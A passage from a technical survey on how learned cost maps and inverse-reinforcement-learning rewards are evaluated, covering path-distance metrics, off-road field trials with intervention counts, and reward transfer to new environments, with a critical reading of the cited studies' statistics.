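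The follow-up replaced the single threshold with precision–recall curves. Precision is the share of accepted paths that are drivable, and recall is the share of drivable paths that the map accepts. A curve shows both for every threshold, so one unusual path can't decide the result. But precision depends on the mix of test paths. If a map accepts 80% of drivable paths and 5% of collision paths, its precision is 94% with equal numbers of each, but 62% with ten collision paths for every drivable one. *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning via Imitation, Simulation, and Adaptation* (Wulfmeier, 2018), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, adds ROC curves, which plot the acceptance rate for drivable paths against the rate for collision paths and don't depend on the mix.

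In the follow-up, Wulfmeier and colleagues used these curves to help evaluate a way of filling the gaps. They first trained a network to reproduce the hand-made cost map, which covers all the ground in view, and then refined it with demonstrations. Compared with starting from random weights, this lowered the NLL only slightly, from 47.5 to 46.8, but it reduced the MHD from 0.218 to 0.182 and significantly improved precision. The network also learned that slopes are drivable and stairs are not, both of which the hand-made map could get wrong. The extra knowledge about obstacles came from the engineers' hand-made rules, so the better map is not evidence that the demonstrations alone contained it.

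### A tilted laser scanner

*Watch This* also tested the effect of sensor misalignment by adding a 1° pitch error to one of the two scanners. At 10 m, this moves its points up or down by about 17 cm relative to the other scanner's. The measured height of flat ground then has a high variance, so the hand-made rule wrongly classifies it as an obstacle.

| Cost map | NLL | MHD | Drivable paths rejected |
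|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-scale network, correct angle | 65.39 | 0.200 | 21% |
| Multi-scale network, tilted | 69.35 | 0.267 | 53% |
| Hand-made, correct angle | 78.13 | 0.284 | 44% |
| Hand-made, tilted | 89.40 | 0.432 | 97% |

By all three metrics, the tilt harms both maps and the network handles it better, but the metrics differ in how serious the damage seems. The network's NLL rises by only 6%, to the value that the standard network had with a correct sensor. However, the network now rejects more than half of the drivable paths, two and a half times as many as before. An engineer who looked only at the NLL might not realise that the vehicle would often get stuck.

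The comparison with the hand-made map slightly favors the network, which could learn to ignore the false obstacles because its training data included demonstrations of people driving over them. The hand-made rule was not adjusted for the fault, but an engineer who knew about the tilt could have corrected the sensor data or relaxed the rule. The experiment shows that learning can compensate for a constant fault present in the training data. If a scanner slips after training, a network trained without that fault may do much worse.

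### Overlap between training and test paths

All these results assume that the test paths are new to the network. To get more training examples, Wulfmeier and colleagues included trajectories that partly overlap, each with a laser map from a different position of the cart. They then split the trajectories at random and don't mention keeping overlapping ones on the same side of the split.

A rough calculation suggests that the overlap was large. If 25,000 trajectories of 15 m were spaced evenly along 120 km of driving, one would start every 4.8 m, and each would share about 10 m with the next. With 5% of the trajectories in the test set, the chance that both neighbours of a test path are also in the test set is only 0.25%. Nearly every test path would then share most of its ground, and the driver's exact movements there, with a path used in training. The drivers also went out in the same city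 every two weeks, so they probably covered many of the same places on different days.

The researchers acknowledge that the samples are not independent, but argue that the different viewpoints are valuable. Laser points become sparser with distance, so the same kerb can look quite different from 3 m and from 12 m away. This variation is a good reason to train on overlapping paths, and it means a network can't simply reuse a memorised answer, but it doesn't justify putting overlapping paths on both sides of the split.

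The random split is therefore a fair test of how well the networks predict driving in places covered by the training data, but a poor test of how they would do on unfamiliar streets. It also favours the networks over the hand-made map, which was not fitted to any of these paths. The comparison among the networks is less affected because all three had the same advantage, although a more flexible network may benefit more from it. Overlap also makes the 1,000 test paths less informative than 1,000 independent ones, and the paper reports no margins of error, so the difference of 0.38 in NLL between the standard and pooling networks could easily be noise.

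Splitting the data by street would have been a stricter test. Splitting by date, as in the Google Maps study, would have prevented overlapping pieces of the same drive from appearing in both the training and test sets, but different drives through the same place could still have appeared in both.

### Success rates and control accuracy

Later researchers also scored what happens when a robot acts on the learned costs. Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov (2020), in *Learning Navigation Costs from Demonstration with Semantic Observations*, compared the multi-scale network's method with their own, which also uses labels such as road and pavement to build a map as the vehicle moves. They trained on four towns in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested on a fifth.

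They reported NLL per step, MHD and two new measures, control accuracy and success rate. Control accuracy is the share of steps at which the model's most probable action matches the expert's. The success rate is the share of trips on which the simulated vehicle, choosing its own actions, reaches the goal without hitting an obstacle and takes at most twice as many steps as the expert.

Their method did better than the older one on NLL (0.446 against 0.595), control accuracy (90.5% against 86.1%) and MHD (3.04 against 4.52). But it succeeded on 91% of trips and the older method on 92%. They had collected only 100 trips per town, so the difference is about one trip, which is too small to show that the older method is better. Still, the results show that a method can improve clearly on the other three measures without making a vehicle noticeably more likely to arrive.

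The opposite happened in a simpler test, a 64 × 64 grid with walls, lawn and lava. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning*, Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov (2020) found nearly equal NLLs for their method (0.153) and the older one (0.160). But the older method failed on 13.7% of trips, compared with 4.4% for theirs, and had twice the MHD. The test used 1,000 maps, so chance can't explain a gap this large.

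A likely reason is that NLL and control accuracy score the model's choices only at points the expert visited. During a trip, the vehicle follows its own choices, so one mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where the learned costs are unreliable. Conversely, many disagreements with the expert are harmless. On a grid, for example, going right and then up is often as good as going up and then right. With a control accuracy of 92.5%, the older method would have less than a 1% chance of matching an expert on all of 60 independent steps, but it reached the goal 86% of the time.

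Success rates are also limited, because they ignore the cost of the path. The grid's true costs were 1 for an empty cell, 0.5 for lawn and 10 for lava, but a vehicle that drives through the lava still succeeds if it arrives in time. In the walker's field, all three candidates would have a success rate of 100%, since N, S and M all reach the goal and none is more than twice as long as another.

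## Path distance and field trials for off-road cost maps

The modified Hausdorff distance (MHD) ignores the order in which a vehicle visits the points of a path. This can hide a serious off-road mistake, in which a vehicle drives a long way into a dead end and has to come back over the same ground. The discrete Fréchet distance detects such detours. But it measures only how closely a planned route resembles a driven one, so several teams have also let vehicles drive themselves using the learned costs and counted how often a person had to take over.

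### Following both paths in order

Eiter and Mannila (1994), in *Computing Discrete Fréchet Distance*, explain the Fréchet distance between two paths with a man walking a dog. The man follows one path and the dog the other. Both can change speed or stand still, but neither can go backwards. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish their paths.

The discrete version uses only the recorded points, u₁ to u_p on one path and v₁ to v_q on the other. The pair starts at (u₁, v₁), and at each step one or both of them move on to their next point. Let c(i, j) be the shortest leash that gets them as far as uᵢ and vⱼ. Then

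c(i, j) = max{ |uᵢ − vⱼ|, min[c(i − 1, j), c(i − 1, j − 1), c(i, j − 1)] }

The minimum picks whichever of the three ways to reach this pair of points needs the shortest leash, and the maximum keeps the leash long enough for the pair itself. The calculation starts with c(1, 1) = |u₁ − v₁| and fills a table of p × q entries. The last entry, c(p, q), is the discrete Fréchet distance.

Suppose a planned path runs 20 m along a track, with points at 0, 10 and 20 m. The vehicle drives to the end, returns to the start and drives to the end again. Every point of each path lies on the other, so the MHD is 0. The table for the Fréchet distance, in metres, is below.

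| Planned ↓ / Driven → | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The answer is 10 m, because the man does best to wait halfway along the track while the dog runs to the end and back. If the track were 200 m long, the distance would be 100 m and the MHD would still be 0. Holladay and Srinivasa's *Distance Metrics and Algorithms for Task Space Path Optimization* gives a similar example of a robot arm that goes round a demonstrated loop in the wrong direction.

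The Fréchet distance does not depend on speed, which is useful when people move at different paces. Papadopoulos, Bascetta and Ferretti (2015), in *Generation of human walking paths*, used it for this reason to compare three cost functions on about 1,000 recorded walks, at speeds from 0.61 to 1.69 m/s. The best function penalizes turning more far from the goal than near it. However, they averaged the weights fitted to the individual walks and tested the average on those same walks rather than on held-out ones.

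The discrete distance depends somewhat on how closely the points are spaced. Eiter and Mannila prove that it exceeds the continuous one by at most the longest gap between neighbouring points. If the planned path above had points only at its two ends, the discrete distance would be 20 m instead of 10 m. The distance is also a maximum, so unlike MHD it can depend on a single stray GPS point.

For the walker, the Fréchet distance is 2 m between N and M, 2.5 m between M and S, and 4.5 m between N and S. The average distance from the planned route to the ten held-out walks is therefore 1.1 m for candidate A, 1.9 m for B and 3.4 m for C. The candidates rank in the same order by MHD.

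### Five cost maps and 356 driven paths

*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues, 2026) uses the discrete Fréchet distance to compare cost maps made from overhead data. Its network combines satellite images, aerial laser scans and mapped roads and trails. The network learned from 1,130 km of GPS traces uploaded by drivers to OpenStreetMap, a public map built by volunteers. The method treats the ground that people drove over as passable and the rest as unknown. It has no behaviour model, so it is not strictly IRL. The resulting map gives each cell a cost but no probabilities for routes, so there is no negative log-likelihood (NLL) to report.

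The data cover 299 areas, or scenes, and the researchers held out 20 for testing. None of the test ground overlaps with the training ground, so the split is stricter than the random one in the Milton Keynes study. The test set contains 356 driven paths averaging 412 m in length.

They compared their map with four others. One uses height as the cost. Another comes from the earlier method in *Trailblazer* (Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), which was trained by passing errors back through a route planner. A third comes from OVerSeeC, which labels satellite images and sets costs to suit a written description of the user's preferences. The last is a hand-designed geometric map that combines slope, ruggedness, step height, vegetation and mapped roads, with weights tuned separately for each site.

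| Cost map | Fréchet distance (mean ± standard deviation) | Cost ratio | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 108.4 ± 18.2 m | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Trailblazer | 91.6 ± 22.7 m | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| OVerSeeC | 77.5 ± 20.1 m | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Geometric, tuned per site | 68.4 ± 17.8 m | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| New learned map | 61.3 ± 14.3 m | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The new map ranks first, 10% ahead of the geometric map, without any tuning for the site. It did better on 62.5% of the individual paths, and the geometric map did as well or better on the rest. A statistical test on the paired results gave p < 0.001, but there are about 18 paths per scene, and paths through the same terrain are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than 356 independent trials would give.

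Even the best result is a Fréchet distance of 61 m for a path of about 400 m. Because this measure is a maximum, the two routes could be far apart most of the way, or they could agree everywhere except where the driver went round one wood. The average MHD for the same routes would have helped to distinguish these cases.

### The closest of four routes

For each map and driven path, Viswanath and colleagues used Yen's algorithm to find the four lowest-cost routes. Each distance in the table is between the driven path and the closest of those four. They compared four routes because there are usually several good ways across open country. A map shouldn't get a bad score just because its lowest-cost route goes left around a hill and the driver went right.

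This is a sensible reason, and unlike in the Seoul study, the same rule applied to every map. But the rule also reduces the penalty for real mistakes. If the evaluator takes the two lowest-cost routes under each of the walker's candidates and scores the closer one, A's average falls from 1.1 m to 0.2 m and B's from 1.9 m to 0.5 m. The muddy route still ranks first under B, but N ranks second, and N is the route scored on seven of the ten walks. Under C, N and M tie for second place. If the algorithm returns N, C scores 0.2 m, the same as A. With three routes allowed, every candidate scores 0.

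The score therefore tests whether the driver's route is among the few lowest-cost routes, but a robot can drive only one of them. A map could rank a dangerous shortcut first and the driver's route fourth without getting a worse score.

How lenient the rule was in practice depends on how much the four routes differed. On a fine grid, the two lowest-cost paths often differ by a single cell, and the paper doesn't describe any method for keeping the routes apart. If the routes were nearly identical, the closest of the four would be little better than the first, and a map could still lose points for an equally good alternative. If they were spread out, the advantage would be larger and would favour maps on which several very different routes have similar costs.

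### Why the ratios cannot rank maps

The other two columns of the table compare the selected route with the driven path on the map under test:

cost ratio = average cost per cell on the selected route / average cost per cell on the driven path

length ratio = length of the selected route / length of the driven path

A cost ratio near 1 means that the driver's path and the planner's path have about the same average cost. That alone doesn't show that the map is good, because a map that gives every cell the same cost always produces a ratio of exactly 1. Viswanath and colleagues note this and use the ratios only as diagnostics.

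In the walker's field, a uniform cost of 1 per metre makes the planner choose the muddy route and lose 2, yet its cost ratio is a perfect 1 on every walk. The true cost function scores slightly worse, averaging 0.96 over the ten walks. Its planned route N costs 1 per metre, as do the nine walks by N and S, but the walk through the mud costs 14/8 = 1.75 per metre, so its ratio is 1/1.75 = 0.57.

The same problem partly affects maps that do contain information. Adding a positive constant to every cell moves the ratio towards 1, even if the planner's route stays the same. If the planner's route averages 0.1 per cell and the driven route averages 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, but adding 1 to every cell raises it to 1.1/1.5 = 0.73.

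The ratios are still useful as diagnostics. OVerSeeC's cost ratio of 0.23 means that its routes crossed ground that its map gave a very low cost but that the drivers had avoided. However, a map can have respectable ratios and still do badly on path distance, as the height map did, with the worst distance of all.

Viswanath and colleagues take their ratio of 0.93 as a sign that the driven route is nearly optimal under the learned costs. This is a little generous, because the ratio leaves out length. Multiplying it by the length ratio gives 0.93 × 0.89 = 0.83, so the selected route's total cost was roughly 17% lower than that of the driver's route. The lowest-cost route on the map may have had an even lower total, since the selected route was only the closest of four.

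### Drivers who follow habit

The average length ratios are all below 1, so the drivers' routes were typically longer than the planners' routes. Viswanath and colleagues suggest that drivers settle for a good enough route. They also acknowledge that driven routes reflect habit and familiarity as well as terrain, so their benchmark measures how closely a planned route matches what people drive, not whether it is the best route.

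A correct cost function can score worse than an incorrect one on such a benchmark. Suppose the walker's field dries out completely, so that M has a cost of only 8, but she keeps using the bridge out of habit. A planner with the true cost function now returns M, which is 2 m from her path on every walk. A function that assigns the bridge a low cost would score 0.

The new map could have learned habits of this kind, because its training pushed the passability of mapped roads and trails towards 1 (the maximum) and that of earlier GPS traces towards 0.75. Other parts of the training favoured gentle slopes, small changes in height and surfaces that reflect laser light well. To see which parts mattered, Viswanath and colleagues took 73 test paths with two possible routes between the same endpoints, one busy and one rarely used, and measured the gap in average passability between the two routes.

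The full method gave 0.98 for the busy routes and 0.78 for the others, a gap of 0.20. The gap was 0.124 without the road and trace targets, and 0.035 with those targets but without the laser-scan rules. Most of the gap therefore appears to come from the laser-scan rules, which encode engineers' assumptions about terrain. This suggests that the map does more than reproduce traffic. But the test relies on busy routes being better, and a track may be busy for other reasons, such as starting at a car park.

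### An all-terrain vehicle near Pittsburgh

Three years earlier, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) had used both a path distance and actual driving to evaluate learned costmaps in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*. They learned costs with maximum entropy IRL from about an hour of driving in a Yamaha all-terrain vehicle, and tested on another 15 minutes. The baseline was an occupancy map, which treats tall objects as obstacles and ignores other differences in the ground.

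They knew that drivers may choose arbitrarily between two ways round an obstacle, so they compared only 7.5 seconds of driving at a time and gave the planner the driver's actual final position as its goal. This removes much of the disagreement about where to go, but the score then barely tests choices between distant routes.

The MHD was 3.22 for the occupancy map and between 1.79 and 1.97 for four learned versions (the paper gives no unit). The gap between the occupancy map and the learned versions is far larger than the differences among the learned versions or the variation between training runs, which was at most 0.05. Among the learned versions, a neural network had both the best score, 1.79, and the worst, 1.97, depending on whether its output passed through a sigmoid, which limits costs to a fixed range. A simple linear function scored 1.85.

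The team then sent the vehicle round a 1.6 km course with slopes and tall grass, following waypoints 50 m apart. A safety driver intervened if the vehicle was about to hit an obstacle or missed a waypoint by more than 4 m. The driver then drove it past the trouble spot so that one obstacle would not count several times.

The learned costs came from an ensemble of 16 networks, whose predictions often differed on unfamiliar ground. The vehicle could use the average prediction, a cautious setting based on the highest predictions, or a bold one based on the lowest. It needed 7 interventions with the occupancy map, 3 with the average, and 4 with each of the other two settings.

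This agrees with the MHD result that the learned maps are better than the occupancy map. The field trial doesn't test the ranking among the learned versions, because it varied the caution setting instead of the type of function. The results seem to come from a single pass per setting. If both maps were equally likely to cause each of the ten interventions, a split of 7 to 3 or worse against the occupancy map would happen about 17% of the time. Pooling all three learned settings (7 interventions in one pass with the occupancy map against 11 in three passes with the learned maps) only lowers this to 14%.

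A related study by many of the same researchers makes the result more believable. In *How Does It Feel?*, Guaman Castro, Triest and colleagues (2022) learned costs from how roughly the ground shook the vehicle, without demonstrations of good routes. On three courses, the learned map reduced interventions from 7 to 3, from 9 to 6 and from 11 to 7. Chance alone would produce a total as lopsided as 27 to 16 about 6% of the time. The researchers repeated runs, three or five times per map, only on shorter courses where they measured how far the vehicle strayed from a straight line.

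The baseline needed an intervention every 57 m on one course and every 350 m on another, so an intervention rate means little without a comparison on the same course.

An important advantage of field trials over path distances is that nobody has to assume the human's route was right. Trials also include sensor errors, steering limits and whatever the vehicle meets after its first mistake. But an intervention count mixes different kinds of failure. In the trial by Triest and colleagues, one of the baseline's interventions happened because excessive caution kept the vehicle from reaching a waypoint in tall grass. That intervention counts the same as one made to prevent an imminent collision.

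### A robot with and without a long-range planner

Viswanath and colleagues also tested their map in the field on a Warthog, a large wheeled robot. It drove seven routes of 195 to 1,680 m at two sites in Texas that were not in the training data. A long-range planner chose waypoints from the learned map, and a short-range planner steered between them using the robot's own sensors. For comparison, they ran the short-range planner alone on four of the routes.

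On those four routes the full system needed 2 interventions and the short-range planner alone needed 14. If the interventions were independent, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but eight of the 14 happened on one route and may have had a common cause. The full system did better on all four routes, which would happen by chance one time in 16. The paper gives one figure per route and system, with no sign of repeated runs. The researchers did not test the short-range planner on the other three routes because driving them without guidance was too dangerous, and those routes might have shown a larger difference.

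The full system's routes were also closer in length to a human operator's. They were 5.5% longer in total, compared with 13.9% for the short-range planner. The paper reports 7.4% over all seven routes, but that figure is the average of the percentages for each route. Averaged the same way, the figure for the first four is 6.3%.

These results are good evidence that a long-range planner with this map helps. They don't confirm the ranking of the five maps by Fréchet distance, because the robot never drove with the other four maps. On one route, the short-range planner climbed an embankment and came dangerously close to a lake, while the full system went around. The geometric map also includes slope, so a long-range planner using it might have avoided the embankment too.

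Two of the longer routes connected the same start and goal. The learned map favoured an established trail over a detour through mixed vegetation, but the robot needed three interventions on the trail and one on the detour. With only one run on each route, this is no reason to think that the map ranked them wrongly, because such small counts are weak evidence about the costs of particular routes.

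### The same four systems by distance and by intervention

A proper check would score several systems by path distance and then drive all of them. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Its networks use a camera image to predict which directions lead to passable long-distance routes. The comparison of metrics is still useful, although the networks are not cost functions inferred from demonstrations. The field results are totals over five courses with a combined length of more than 1.5 km.

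| System | MHD | Interventions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on routes planned from satellite maps | 3.76 | 2 | 326 s |
| Long Range Navigator, an earlier method | 4.04 | 8 | 506 s |
| No long-range prediction | 5.5 | 16 | 504 s |
| Trained on human demonstrations only | 8.9 | 6 | 519 s |

The same system ranks first on every measure, but the order of the others changes. The system trained only on demonstrations has by far the worst MHD but the second-fewest interventions. Sivaprakasam and colleagues explain that it was too cautious. It often stayed on the main trail when a shorter way was available, but unlike the Long Range Navigator, it didn't get stuck in dead ends. MHD penalises the missed shortcuts, while the intervention count mostly reflects dead ends and dangerous ground. The cautious system is also the slowest, although the three slowest systems' times are within 3% of each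 other.

This study also differs from the other two in its reference path for MHD, which is the best route on a complete map built from satellite images and driving data rather than a path that a person drove. This avoids the problem of drivers' habits, but it requires trusting the map. This choice of reference also favours the winning system, which learned from routes planned on maps of the same kind.

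## Whether a good score carries over to a new environment

A learned reward is most useful where nobody has demonstrated anything yet, such as a kitchen the robot has never seen. Robotics researchers often test their methods on simulated users, whose true rewards they chose, and report how close the learned reward comes. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, used simulated users to test whether a good score on such metrics in one task predicts good behaviour in the next.

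### Weight alignment and relative reward

Suppose the reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features. Let w be the list of the user's true weights and ŵ the learned list. Weight alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

alignment = (ŵ · w) / (|ŵ| |w|)

It is 1 if the two lists are proportional, whatever their scale. Relative reward compares behaviour instead:

relative reward = true reward of the path planned with ŵ / true reward of the path planned with w

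If rewards are negative, as costs are, Wilde and Alonso-Mora invert the fraction so that 1 is always the best score. Wilde and colleagues had already used both metrics in their simulations of slider feedback.

For the walker, the features are metres, muddy metres and bridge crossings, and the true weights are 1, 1 and 0.

| Candidate | Alignment | Relative reward | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
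| B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 2 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.92 | 1 |

Alignment puts B first, although B sends the walker through the mud. Alignment also depends on the units. Measuring mud in 6 m stretches instead of metres changes no route's cost, but the alignments become 0.994 for A, 0.988 for B and 0.95 for C, which puts A first. Relative reward has a similar weakness because it changes when a constant is added to every walk's cost. Adding 100 would raise B's score from 0.86 to 0.98 without changing the route or the loss.

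Wilde and Alonso-Mora give an example with a robot that drives at constant speed and can choose how tightly it turns. The user cares equally about the path's length and jerkiness. Two estimates of this preference are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions.

| Weights (length, jerk) | Alignment | True reward, task 1 | True reward, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | −5.84 | −3.39 |
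| Estimate: 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| Estimate: 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | −6.36 | −3.39 |

The second task differs only in where the goal is, yet the estimates swap places. Alignment can't tell them apart in either task. (The paper prints a relative reward of .1 for the last estimate in task 2, but its regret there is zero, so the ratio must be 1.)

### Two worst cases

Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove two theorems about how misleading these scores can be. The first is that the loss in true reward has no upper limit, however close the alignment is to 1, unless it is exactly 1. Two lists of weights that aren't proportional must disagree about some trade-off, and a larger task can make the resulting loss arbitrarily large. Suppose each metre walked costs 1 and each muddy metre costs 1 more, but an estimate puts the extra cost of mud at 0.99, which gives an alignment of 0.99999. The straight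 route crosses 1,000 m of mud and the dry detour is 1,995 m long. The muddy route costs 1,990 under the estimate, so the walker takes it, but its true cost is 2,000. She loses 5, or 5,000 if every distance is a thousand times longer.

This loss is only 0.25% in proportion at either size, but proportional losses can also be large when alignment is high. Suppose the walker's true cost is 1 per metre and 0.01 per nettle, and the estimate ignores nettles. The alignment is 0.99995. A planner using the estimate would choose a 10 m path through 10,000 nettles over a clear 11 m path, at a true cost of 110 instead of 11.

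According to the second theorem, relative reward can be arbitrarily close to 0 in some test tasks, however high it is in the training task. In the same example, the estimate has a perfect relative reward of 1 in a field without nettles, but only 0.1 in the field with 10,000 nettles and 0.001 in one with a million.

Both theorems allow any test task, including one designed to defeat a particular estimate. A restricted set of tasks can have a much better worst case. In any field of only mud and dry ground, candidate A's relative reward is at least 0.5. At worst, it avoids a stretch of mud by taking a dry detour almost four times as long, when crossing the mud would have cost the walker 2 per metre. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show how often the metrics fail in practice.

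### Correlations over 1,000 pairs

Wilde and Alonso-Mora tested this on three planning problems: navigation near people, driving beside another car, and a robot arm serving drinks. They drew 100 random sets of weights, used some as the true weights of simulated users, and treated every set as a possible estimate of each user's weights. The experiment involved no learning. For each of 1,000 pairs of a user and a task, they calculated how strongly the scores were correlated across the estimates. The table shows the average correlations. Pearson's coefficient measures how well the scores fit a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well they agree on the order of the estimates.

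| Correlation | Navigation | Driving | Serving drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and relative reward, Pearson | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Alignment and relative reward, Spearman | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Training and test reward, Pearson | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Training and test reward, Spearman | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The correlations varied widely around their averages. In the navigation problem, the Pearson correlation between alignment and reward ranged from −0.30 to 0.96, and the correlation between training and test reward ranged from −0.50 to 0.97. In the drinks problem, test reward usually followed training reward closely, but the lowest correlation between them was −0.21.

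Wilde and Alonso-Mora conclude that neither metric reliably predicts how well an estimate will do in a new environment. For driving, this slightly understates the usefulness of relative reward. Its Spearman correlation of 0.76 means that the better estimates in training were usually the better ones in testing, which is enough for choosing between methods. Some of the low correlations are also harmless, because in several driving tasks almost every estimate produced a nearly optimal path and there was little difference in reward to predict.

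The random estimates are a more serious limitation. Two unrelated sets of positive weights like these have an average alignment of about 0.8, so many of the estimates were no better than guesses. A learning algorithm should produce estimates much closer to the truth, and the correlations could well be lower there because alignment would vary less. For one simulated user, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 still had less than a quarter of the best relative reward, on a scale adjusted to the range in that task.

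### Rewards that absorb their surroundings

Wilde and Alonso-Mora changed the task but kept the same features. A harder test changes what the agent's actions do. In a transfer test, researchers learn a reward in one environment, train a new policy on it in another and score that policy. Levine and colleagues had done this with new Objectworld maps, but the rules of movement stayed the same.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains why a learned reward can fail when the environment's dynamics change. Potential shaping adds a bonus, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to the reward. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged in any environment if the bonus is computed from the state s′ that the action actually reaches. But a reward that depends only on the state and action has to use the state that the action reached in the original environment,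 so the bonus is wrong when the same action leads to a different state in the new one.

Suppose a method has learned a cost for each of the walker's moves, equal to how much worse the move is than the best available one. In the original field, every step along the northern route costs 0, setting off south costs 1 and setting off straight ahead costs 2. These costs give the right route and the exact differences between the routes. If someone then locks the bridge on the northern route, a step towards it leaves the walker where she is but still costs 0, because it was the best move in the original field. Unless the planner is required to reach the destination, it will have her repeat that step forever instead of going south at a cost of 1.

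The simplest version of adversarial IRL learns just this kind of reward. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from those of the current policy, using

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)]

where D is the estimated probability that the move came from the expert. Once the policy behaves exactly like the expert, D is one half everywhere, so exp f(s, a) must equal π(a | s). The learned f is then the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, the recipe from the first section that fits any behaviour perfectly.

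Fu and colleagues replace f by

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h can absorb any shaping, and g depends only on the state, so it cannot encode where an action leads. g provably equals the true reward plus a constant if the outcome of each action is certain, the states are sufficiently connected and the true reward depends only on the state. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also states the last condition, which excludes any reward that penalizes effort or fuel use.

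In one transfer test, an agent learned to reach a goal by going round a wall on the left, and then had to go round on the right. It did so consistently only with the state-only reward. With rewards that also depended on the action, it went back to the old path, which was now blocked. The second test used a reward learned from a simulated four-legged "ant", two of whose legs were then shrunk and disabled. A new policy trained on the state-only reward had an average return of 130.3, compared with −58.8 for copying the old policy and 315.5 for training on the true reward. The learned reward was clearly useful, but the paper's description of the transferred behaviour as "optimal or near-optimal" is too generous here.

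On each of four standard tasks where the environment stayed the same, the unrestricted reward instead did better than the state-only one, by 1,840 to 892 on a running "half-cheetah". A researcher who tested only in an unchanged environment would have picked the unrestricted reward, which fails in the maze.

Later papers reused these tests. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used the same environments, again without demonstrations in the changed environments. *f-IRL* (2020) reports a return of 232.5 on the disabled ant for its own method and 130.3 for Fu and colleagues' method. But 232.5 is the best of several runs, while 130.3 is the average of five, so the true gap is probably smaller.

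### One reward in several environments

Demonstrations from several environments can rule out rewards that would fit the demonstrations from just one. Suppose only the cost of mud is unknown and the walker always takes the lowest-cost route. If she takes N in the original field, mud must cost her more than 0.67 per metre. If she takes M when only 3 m of mud are left, it must cost less than 1.33. If she takes N again in a field with 4.5 m of mud, the lower limit rises to 0.89. Another field with 6 m of mud would not narrow the range further.

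Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a test that a computer can run before anyone collects demonstrations. Each environment has one free number for each of its n states, so two environments have 2n. Because both environments must imply the same reward, these numbers must satisfy a set of linear equations. If the equations have rank 2n − 1, only the harmless constant remains free. This held for all 100 random pairs of environments they tried.

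If part of the state changes independently of everything the agent does, like the weather, the reward can never be fully identified, however many environments the demonstrations come from. But a reward can transfer without being identifiable. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with the existing data works in a new environment if and only if demonstrations from that environment would not narrow the set of compatible rewards any further. In a windy grid world, demonstrations from four experts who had faced different wind patterns were enough to learn a reward that worked for any other pattern, although many rewards still fitted the data.

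This result assumes exact knowledge of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how a learned reward can fail to transfer without that knowledge. In its example, there are two states and the expert wants to be in the second. Her actions have no effect on where she goes next in the first environment, and one action has a tiny effect in the second environment. The rank condition holds however tiny that effect is. But she acts almost at random in both environments, so a reward with the opposite sign explains her behaviour nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment where actions matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward would head for the state she wants to leave.

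Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ, which measures how much the undetectable changes to the reward differ between the two environments. Their bound on the loss in any new environment is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), so halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. They also prove that a reward learned in a single environment transfers, with some error, to environments that are similar enough.

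Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment for each new demonstration. It picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They tested this with sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the learner's worst loss over 1,000 environments it had never seen.

| Method | Worst loss × 100, evenly varied training set | Worst loss × 100, unevenly varied training set |
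|---|---|---|
| IRL, learner chooses environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With data from only one environment, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) did worse than copying the expert's actions. The learned reward transferred better than a policy only when the demonstrations came from several environments, even though better transfer is the usual argument for learning a reward. Choosing environments carefully made a large difference only when the training set was uneven, because some environments were then much more informative than others.

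In a second experiment with 100 mazes, the learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert moved at random there, which showed that she had no preference among the other cells. This information mattered in other environments, unlike what could be learned from the environments without consequences in the previous example.

More demonstrations can't remove all of the error, however. When a new environment depends on some aspect of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, the error bound that Villin and colleagues prove includes an extra term that only different environments can reduce.

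### When demonstrations are scarce

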